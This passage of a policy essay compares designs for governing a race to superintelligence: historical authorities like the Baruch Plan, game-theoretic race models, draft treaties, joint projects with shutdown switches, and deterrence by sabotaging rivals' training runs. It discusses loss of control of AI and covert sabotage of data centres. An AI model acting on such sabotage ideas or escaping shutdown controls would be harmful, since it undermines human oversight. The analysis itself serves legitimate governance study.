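| −5 | 1/4 |
| −17 | 1/10 |
| −97 | 1/50 |

A treaty that takes effect only when both rivals sign protects each from the other's refusal to sign, but not from the authority itself. Hobbes's case for a central authority is strongest when the alternative is terrible. A state that valued an abusive authority at −17 could accept a one-in-two chance of abuse if the arms race would probably end in nuclear war, and so had a value of −7 instead of 1.

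Kant doubted that a world government would even keep the peace. In *Perpetual Peace*, he warned that laws lose force as a government's reach grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would eventually decay into anarchy. He preferred a peace based on balance and vigorous competition between separate peoples to one based on weakening them all.

Kant's claim about size now looks too strong, since India has an elected government and more people than the whole world had in his time. But Indians who fear their government can go abroad, which would be impossible under a world state.

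### Dividing the power

Locke wanted a limited government that its subjects could remove. The American founders tried to design one for thirteen states that already had their own governments. James Madison wrote in the *Federalist* essays of 1788 that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. The Constitution divided federal power among Congress, a president and courts. States needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime, but they retained their militias. Congress could not fund an army for more than two years at a time.

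Madison answered fears of federal tyranny by estimating that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney built a general theory on this example in *Bounding Power* (2007). He argued that people need protection from both anarchy, in which they have no common government, and hierarchy, in which they have an unrestrained one. As weapons become more destructive and reach farther, people need common restraints over a wider area. Deudney thought members could provide these by binding one another, without creating a ruler over them all. He called such an arrangement "negarchy" and considered the early United States an example, neither an ordinary state nor a group of independent ones.

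Dividing power makes abuse less likely but enforcement harder. Suppose three bodies must all agree before an authority can punish anyone, and each has a 30 per cent chance of supporting an abuse. If they decide independently, all three will support it less than 3 per cent of the time. But if each approves 90 per cent of justified penalties, all three will approve only 73 per cent of them, and the fine needed to deter cheating rises from the earlier example's 2 to about 2.7. If one government controls all three bodies, their decisions are no longer independent, and the chance of abuse returns to 30 per cent.

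The American union prevented war between its members for 72 years. But the members had just fought on the same side against Britain, so their record is weak evidence about states that begin as enemies.

The peace ended over slavery. In November 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave state, and seven states seceded before he took office. The federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers, most of them in the West. Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it already existed, but slaveholders feared what a growing majority in the free states would do later. This was a commitment problem, because even under a shared constitution his promise could not bind later governments. The war killed roughly 700,000 people, and it lasted four years partly because the states could still raise armies against the central government, as Madison had said they could.

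Those divisions of power had protected slaveholders from the federal government while leaving nearly four million enslaved people unprotected from slaveholders. Deudney's theory explains how members of a union can feel safe from the centre, but it is less useful for explaining how people oppressed by those members could be protected.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed a central authority over nuclear technology. The idea came from a State Department study, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, whose main scientific adviser was J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the report assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so a United Nations agency would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant with military uses. The agency would spread the plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so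 that if the agency collapsed, no state would be left with all of them.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a modified version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, because it would need to know more than any government to recognise misuse. Its monopoly on dangerous plants would also simplify inspection, because finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation.

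Baruch wanted punishment to be swift and certain. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so any of them could veto its own punishment. Baruch proposed to remove that veto for atomic violations only.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of steps.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
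|---|---|---|
| First step | Set up controls and penalties | Ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Under the Authority | Under national control |
| Penalties | No veto to protect a violator | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

The United States proposed a central authority and the Soviet Union a binding rule, and each proposal suited the government that made it. Under the American plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to a resource survey at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe call this order a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process halfway through, losing little. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its only atomic advantage before anyone could check whether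 the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

In June 1948, Gromyko answered the objection that states might break a ban by saying that the same argument could be used against any international agreement, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1948). That is true, but a violation of this ban could destroy cities, unlike a violation of a postal treaty.

He also described the proposed Authority as an American-controlled international trust that American monopolies would run as they pleased. The previous year, he had objected that a majority would control the new body and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill (UN Security Council, *Security Council official records, 2nd year*, 1947). Soviet diplomats argued that such a body could hold back a country's economic development by deciding where to build plants.

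This was partly propaganda, but the fear was reasonable. An agency that recruited the world's leading atomic experts in 1946 would have hired mostly Americans and their wartime partners. The Commission's vote at the end of December also illustrated the Soviet complaint, as ten members supported the plan and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then prevented the plan's adoption.

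It is much less clear that a better design would have succeeded. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Moscow did become more flexible about inspection. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that his country seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. But the bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto.

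The United States also had fears. It was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces while Soviet troops remained in Europe, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, and it refused to surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that each of several causes was enough on its own to make the talks fail. The episode therefore shows that states can fear a proposed authority, but it does not show that this fear made the talks fail.

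### A veto for the strongest

The Security Council could not have been created without the veto that Baruch wanted to limit, because in 1945 none of the great powers would have joined a body that could order a war against it. The veto left them with little to fear from the Council, but also kept the Council from doing much to restrain them.

The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over China's seat when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The Council recommended helping South Korea and asked the United States to appoint a commander for the forces, which fought under the United Nations flag. The Soviet delegate returned in August and could then block further decisions.

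Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto over atomic matters was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was war, which a veto could not prevent. The Korean War suggests that the veto had some value. With no Soviet veto to stop it, the Security Council gave legal authority and an American commander to a war against a Soviet ally, much as Gromyko had feared an atomic authority might do.

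On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. Eleven of the Council's fifteen members had voted for it and three had abstained. The Council has acted more forcefully against weaker states, as in 1990, when it authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. For a small state without a powerful friend, the five permanent members together can still be the kind of authority Locke warned about, a protector more dangerous than the rivals it restrains.

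### Coal, steel and American protection

The European Coal and Steel Community was a more successful central authority. Schuman proposed it for France and Germany, and it took effect in 1952 with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as the other members. A nine-member High Authority made decisions that bound companies in all six countries, and its members promised not to take instructions from any government. The High Authority could tax coal and steel production, lend money for investment, forbid cartels and fine firms.

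The High Authority's power had limits. It relied on national authorities to collect its fines and needed the consent of a council of ministers for its most drastic measures. When it asked for crisis powers to deal with a coal glut in 1959, the governments refused. An assembly could dismiss it, and a court heard complaints against it from companies and governments. The members therefore had a common judge, which Locke said the subjects of an absolute monarch lack.

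The arrangement also treated former enemies as equals. Before 1952, an Allied body supervised the coal and steel of the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland. West Germany accepted shared control partly because it replaced foreign control, while France gained a say over the industries that had armed Germany. The Soviet Union saw no comparable gain in the Baruch Plan.

American protection explains much, but not all, of why France could take this risk. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and had the same protector, but they built no common authority and came close to war over Cyprus in 1974.

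American protection was also not enough to make the six governments share an army. In 1952 they signed a treaty to create one, but the French parliament rejected it two years later. West Germany rearmed inside NATO instead, under an American supreme commander. The Coal and Steel Community is good evidence that former enemies will obey a common authority over an important industry while someone else guarantees their safety, but weak evidence that they would give such an authority their weapons without that guarantee.

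### When a government collapses or begins again

A central authority can also cause fear by failing. In *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict* (1993), the political scientist Barry Posen studied what happens when a government that kept several groups at peace collapses. Those groups suddenly have to provide for their own safety, and they judge one another's intentions partly by what happened the last time they fought.

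Posen argued that the security dilemma can be especially severe at this point. The groups often depend mainly on infantry who believe in their cause, and the solidarity that helps a group defend itself looks to others like preparation for attack. Some groups inherit more of the old army than others and have reason to use the advantage before it disappears. Small communities surrounded by another group are hard to defend, so members of their own group elsewhere may attack first to rescue them.

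Posen compared Yugoslavia, where Serbs and Croats went to war in 1991, with Russia and Ukraine, which separated peacefully that year. He thought a less hostile history and the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine had helped keep the peace. Ukraine gave up the weapons by 1996, and Russia attacked it in 2014. The danger that follows the collapse of a central authority can evidently last for decades, although a war that much later must have other causes too.

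Rebuilding a common government is dangerous for a different reason. Barbara Walter reported in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that negotiation ended 55 per cent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990, but only 20 per cent of civil wars. States can keep separate armies after making peace, but the two sides in a civil war usually have to disarm and live under one government. Neither side can then defend itself if the other cheats or captures the new state.

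Walter found that civil war settlements usually failed unless an outside power guaranteed the safety of both sides while they disarmed. Outside powers may choose the easier cases, so her comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the guarantee. But the mechanism is convincing, and it implies that a world authority would be hard to establish. Rival states that merged their forces would be taking the step that civil war enemies find hardest, with no outside power to guarantee their safety.

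The European and American founders did not require states to give up their own forces. France kept its army, West Germany did not yet have one to give up, and the American states kept their militias. An authority over one dangerous technology might also avoid disarming its members, if they could still defend themselves without that technology.

### The founding of an AI authority

Advanced AI makes that condition harder to meet. If one state were gaining the decisive lead that Rendall and colleagues warn about, a rival would have reason to fear that state while governments negotiated an authority. Once the authority existed, the rival would have reason to fear whoever controlled its most capable systems, and these could be the same people. If the leading state supplied most of the chips, models and staff, other members would worry about the authority as Moscow did about Baruch's Authority.

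An AI authority could copy the Acheson–Lilienthal idea and spread its data centres among its members, but this would probably reassure them less than spreading atomic plants would have. Baruch estimated that a state that seized a plant might need a year to build a bomb, or less with secret preparations. A state that seized a data centre containing an unprotected model could copy the model and use it at once. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a further lead stops mattering. So while members with equal atomic plants could deter each other, one member might still pull ahead if they had equal data centres.

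A leading state could try to reduce the fear before any authority exists. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that this would serve American interests, because a rival that expected domination might start a war to prevent it.

Two problems make the promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that present behaviour and penalties may mean little once the United States is far more powerful. The second, the type shift problem, is that governments and their aims change. A rival may trust today's president but still fear the next one, or fear how great power would change anyone who held it.

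Like the simple sacrifices discussed earlier, spending money to show good faith solves neither problem, because a state that plans to dominate would spend at least as much as a peaceful state to look peaceful. In Patell and Guest's model, the promise restrains an aggressive leader only if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as they would gain from domination.

The measures available now are modest. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how its AI models behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Legislation to give Congress that control would need careful drafting, because an earlier war powers bill covered only combat by members of the armed forces lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and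 be over in a day.

Patell and Guest also consider stronger mechanisms, which they describe as speculative and far outside what Washington would accept today:

- Escrow would place American assets in a third party's hands, to be lost if the promise were broken. The best candidate may be AI chips in another country, which American developers could use remotely and the host could destroy.
- Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to be sure that nobody could deceive the weapons and that the United States had no large arsenal without the restriction. A weapon that refuses to work outside a certain area would be simpler, since it only has to know where it is.
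- Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important assets after an American first strike, for example by cutting the power to military data centres.

A deposit in escrow might not deter a leader that AI has made much richer. A deposit worth 60 to a leader would deter it if it expected to gain 50 from domination. If AI made the leader so rich that losing the deposit hurt only a tenth as much, the deposit would be worth 6 to it and would no longer deter it. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A leader with overwhelming power might also take its deposit back by force, although it would have to strike the host and the victim at the same time.

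Automatic penalties have a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief, but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions had returned. The procedure could restore sanctions without a vote, but it still relied on states to enforce them.

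An even stronger guarantee would be AI models that refuse to help attack another country, whoever gives the order. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to verify that the known models refuse and that no secret ones exist. Every later model that these models help build would also have to refuse. Patell and Guest warn that a technique that could make good principles permanent could do the same for bad ones.

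An American promise not to abuse overwhelming power may be more likely to reassure rivals who are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival considers domination five times as bad as a preventive war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, it will hold off only if it puts the chance of abuse at 20 per cent or less. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that such power is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, it can tolerate an 80 per cent chance of abuse. The promise also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

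Reassurance could backfire, however, by suggesting that the danger is real. Suppose the same rival puts the chance of abuse at 90 per cent, which makes the overall chance of domination 22.5 per cent. New limits on AI weapons lead it to lower the chance of abuse to 60 per cent, and the overall chance falls to 15 per cent. But if the limits also lead it to put the chance that such weapons are possible at 80 per cent, the overall chance rises to 24 per cent, and the rival has more reason to attack than it had before the limits.

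## Treaty, inspectorate or joint project for states building advanced AI

A government that is afraid of a rival's AI might attack it or try to build superintelligence first. Inspection could be enough to end that race if each state would stop once it knew the others had stopped (an assurance problem). If a state would still want to continue (an enforcement problem), ending the race would require penalties or a share for the other states in whatever the winner gains.

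### A model of the race

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually assume that governments would race regardless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper uses a model to find out when the critics' assumption holds.

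In the model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause. A state that builds superintelligence safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*. If the winner loses control of it, both get −*C*. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
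- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, can be larger than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about who can succeed, or whether anyone can. When it is low, a small lead or a little corner-cutting decides the race.

Racing makes a state faster but less safe. Roussel and colleagues assume that a racing state that wins will cause a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, and that a pausing state never will. The 15 per cent is their judgement, informed by surveys of experts. In those surveys, the typical estimate of the chance of human extinction was about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster more broadly defined.

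A pause in this model is also milder than the word suggests, because when both states pause, one still wins and builds superintelligence safely. The choice is therefore closer to careful versus reckless development than to a ban versus a race. A government that expected to get nothing during a real moratorium might find stopping less attractive than the model implies.

Suppose two equal states are in a race in which the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, but its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) because it may lose control of what it builds. The payoffs for all four combinations of racing and pausing determine the highest level of suspicion at which a state should still pause, where suspicion is the probability that the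 rival is racing.

| Cost of losing control, *C* | Highest suspicion at which pausing makes sense |
|---|---|
| 1 | None: racing is better whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 10 | Any: pausing is better whatever the rival does |

A *C* of 4 means that the difference in value between losing the race and a catastrophe is four times the difference between winning and losing. Up to a *C* of about 1.6, the states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a Stag Hunt. Above about 8.9, neither state would race even if its rival did.

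The result changes if one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused (a gap of 0.2). The leader gains little by cutting corners, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, only the laggard races.

| Outcome | When it arises | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
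| Both pause | Both states think losing control would be terrible | Shared evidence about the danger, with little enforcement |
| Both race | The states are close, and winning seems worth the risk | Penalties, or a share in the winner's gains |
| Trust problem: both pause or both race | The states are close, and each would pause if the other did | Inspection and reassurance |
| Only the laggard races | One state is well ahead | Penalties or benefits aimed at the laggard |

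With a *C* of 1, an expected penalty of about 0.22, or roughly a fifth of the value of a safe win, would make pausing the better choice for two equal states. Sharing the gains could also help. If the winner left the loser with 0.3 (*W* = 0.7), the two states would be in a Stag Hunt, and inspection might be enough. But this raises the commitment problem again, because the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming far stronger.

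Uncertainty makes pausing easier because it reduces what a state gains by cutting corners. If σ is 0.2, a state that races has only a 68 per cent chance of beating an equal that pauses, and once *C* passes 2.2, each state does better to pause whatever the other does. A breakthrough that made the path to superintelligence clear could therefore turn a stable pause into a trust problem, or a trust problem into a race. The results also depend on the assumed 15 per cent risk from racing. If that risk were 5 per cent, the Prisoner's Dilemma would last until *C* reached 2.9 instead of 1.6.

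Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This matters when Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, because part of their evidence is the institute's own open letter and polling. It doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check. The government actions the paper lists date mostly from 2023 and 2024. One was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

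### Enmity, information and trust

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a race between teams that can win by skimping on safety. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them. Disaster is therefore no worse than losing to a team when *e* is 1. Roussel and colleagues allowed disaster to be worse than that, which is how they found the trust problem and the case in which only the laggard races.

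If teams' capabilities vary over the same range as their safety levels, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity always helps, and merging teams usually does, which is an argument for a joint project. More information does not always help, because a leading team that can see a competitor close behind has a reason to cut corners. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival was keeping to a limit could therefore do harm if they also revealed how close it was to catching up. It would be safer for them to report only whether each state complied.

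Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, called the race a "trust dilemma", another name for a Stag Hunt. For the sake of argument, they accepted the premises of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But a government that believes this should also expect rivals to attack its project, fear losing control of something that could defeat a great power's army, and worry about what the few people in charge of it might do at home. Both sides should therefore prefer mutual restraint to winning.

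In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. A state with these payoffs can hold back as long as it puts the chance that its rival is racing at no more than eight ninths, so even poor inspection would be enough. They even suggest that the danger of war could be enough to enforce restraint.

Almost everything depends on that 2, and another example in the same paper shows how a government might see things differently. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. The United States then does better to go ahead, unless an agreement would bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

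Governments may also be wrong about whether they are in a race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American rush to win could push China into racing. They also report that Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, *W* is lower than advocates of racing suppose, and a pause is easier to sustain.

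### A treaty to stop development

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but leave existing AI in use. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would block even some new models no larger than those already public in 2025.

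Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s could pass the lower threshold in 18 days but would need five years to reach the upper one.

Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits, so the draft also restricts research. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think this ban is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and American and Chinese officials could interview many of them.

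The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could join, and those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

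The consensus rule weakens the treaty where suspicion is greatest. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country, but only if the Council agreed by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory. To compensate, the draft would have the technical body give both governments everything it learns, so that their intelligence services could check it.

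Punishment has the same problem. The Council can call for sanctions, and any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may, as a last resort, take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, and the Council reviews the strike afterwards. But the Council could not condemn either founding member without that member's own vote, and a nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate for an attack on its own territory. Like the Security Council, this treaty would be much more effective against small states than between the largest ones.

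The treaty's main attraction is that it slows the shift in power that makes a declining state want to attack. The protection is incomplete because the chips would still exist, so a state that openly broke the treaty might quickly train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues considered requiring states to dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, after which a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version to preserve the benefits of existing AI. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for either version, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

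### An agency to inspect

An agency modelled on the IAEA would require less of states. States and companies would keep their own AI. The agency would inspect them and report violations, as the IAEA does to the Security Council, but could not punish anyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for such an agency in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty that borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

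An inspectorate needs a rule to inspect against, as the IAEA has in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and governments have agreed on no equivalent limit for AI. The nuclear treaty also let five states keep their weapons, and an AI version that exempted the United States and China would not cover the race that matters most.

Such an agency is suited to reducing distrust between states, but it would do little to stop two states that both prefer to race, especially since each has a veto in the Security Council.

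### A joint project

Inspection may also come too late. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argued that AI could become dangerous during training, before there is a finished model to test. They proposed giving a single international project a monopoly on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Everyone else would have to stay below a computing limit, which they suggested setting at 10²⁴ operations.

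MAGIC would operate under heavy security in a neutral country such as Singapore, with its most sensitive systems cut off from the internet. It would build more capable systems only after proving its existing ones were safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments.

If both rivals joined, a joint project would help even when each would otherwise prefer to race, because sharing the gains reduces the winner's advantage and a single team has no competitor. But members would still have to check that nobody was breaking the ban outside the project, so they would need much of the inspection that a treaty requires. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that one centre might solve safety problems more slowly than many independent groups, and that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. They do not address whether governments would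 agree to join.

Intelsat is a precedent for sharing a strategic technology. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on usage, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote at first. Important decisions required another 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed at least some European support. Intelsat achieved global coverage in five years, and its permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

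Intelsat is good evidence that allies will share a technology that one of them dominates, but not that rivals will. Washington wanted it partly as a victory over the Soviet Union, which launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small and harmless, but a rival superintelligence project could threaten everyone.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan by the research organisation Forethought, builds on this precedent. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every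 founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allowed, decrypting the models would require the consent of two thirds of the founders.

These safeguards protect America's allies from America, but they offer China much less. China could join later but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that Washington would refuse to include it. Countries that stopped training frontier models would receive shares in the project, cheap access to its AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get decisively ahead. Beijing could see this as the sort of sudden shift in power that gives a declining state reason to attack, and its only protection would be the future winner's promise. The plan lists racing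 or conflict among the downsides of leaving China out.

The first treaty would be temporary, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's smaller members got better terms in their permanent settlement, but the United States still needed their cooperation to run a worldwide network, and it might not need other countries' cooperation after AGI.

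A bad central design can also be hard to undo. In *Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes and concluded that locking in an inadequate structure could be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They argued that a central body has advantages in efficiency and political power but may become slow and brittle, and that strict rules make it harder to attract members. An AI authority would face both problems, because it would have to change its limits as algorithms improved and would most need the states with the most to give up.

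### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects both a moratorium on advanced AI and a bid by one state to monopolize it. It argues that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would stop, and that without verification each side would keep developing them in secret. It also argues that a national project to win the race would be visible from space, and that rivals would act before it succeeded.

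Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to deter one another instead, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any government that tries to dominate the world through AI risks sabotage by rivals, who could degrade its training runs, attack its power and cooling systems or, at worst, bomb its data centres. Burying the data centres would protect them poorly and could make construction take three to five times as long.

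MAIM deals directly with shifting power by letting a state that is falling behind try to disable the project that threatens it. That state does not have to believe its rival's promises or start a general war, and nobody has to found an authority or hand over weapons.

But each state has to decide for itself which projects are dangerous. Suppose that one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that a rival's intelligence service recognises 95 per cent of such bids but also misjudges 5 per cent of harmless projects. Half of the projects it flags will then be harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to hide sabotage. The state running the project can therefore also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, so relying on covert sabotage could make governments more suspicious of each other even while it deterred them.

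Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They recommend building data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site complied. If so, MAIM is partly a way to get rivals to accept an inspectorate.

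| Design | Who decides | Who inspects | Who punishes | Who owns the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to stop development | The United States and China, by consensus | A technical body and both countries' intelligence services | Member states | Its present owners, who may not build anything stronger |
| Agency like the IAEA | Member states | The agency's staff | The Security Council or individual states | States and companies |
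| MAGIC | Member states | Members check one another | Members, by withholding chips | The project |
| Intelsat-style project | The United States, with a veto for allies on major decisions | Members | Members, by cutting off AI trade | The project's shareholders |
| Threatened sabotage | Each state for itself | Spies, and inspectors if rivals admit them | Each state for itself | Each state or its companies |

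None of these designs gives a central authority enough force of its own to punish a great power. A joint project comes closest to a central authority because it would own the technology. But its member states would still have to deal themselves with a large non-member state that refused to stop building advanced AI.

### What governments have agreed

Governments had adopted none of these designs by December 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements let officials talk but do not limit what either country may build.

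Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Spoken agreements can bind states in principle, but the Vienna Convention on treaties covers only written ones, and without a text it is hard to establish what either side promised.

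Leaders of other states issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in September 2026. It may pressure Washington and Beijing, but it does not legally bind them or the leaders who issued it.

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it. Neither can inspect a data centre or give a government orders. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal is not binding, though a founding charter could bind the states that ratified it.

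The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding on states that ratify it. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but not national defence, and it sets no limit on how powerful AI may become. No binding agreement restrains the United States and China from racing to superintelligence.

Talks without legal force could still help with a trust problem. An incident channel, for example, would let one government ask another whether a failed training run was an accident or an attack. A dialogue could also change how each side judges the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states that both raised their estimate of *C* from 1 to 3 would move from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt. If only one did so, it would still race, because it would know that the other was going to race.

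## Whether rival AI companies are in the position of states

A treaty on superintelligence would bind states, but companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers it would cover. These companies compete with one another, and their leaders describe a fear of falling behind much like the fear between states. Companies may still be easier to restrain than states, because each is already subject to a government.

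### The fear of falling behind

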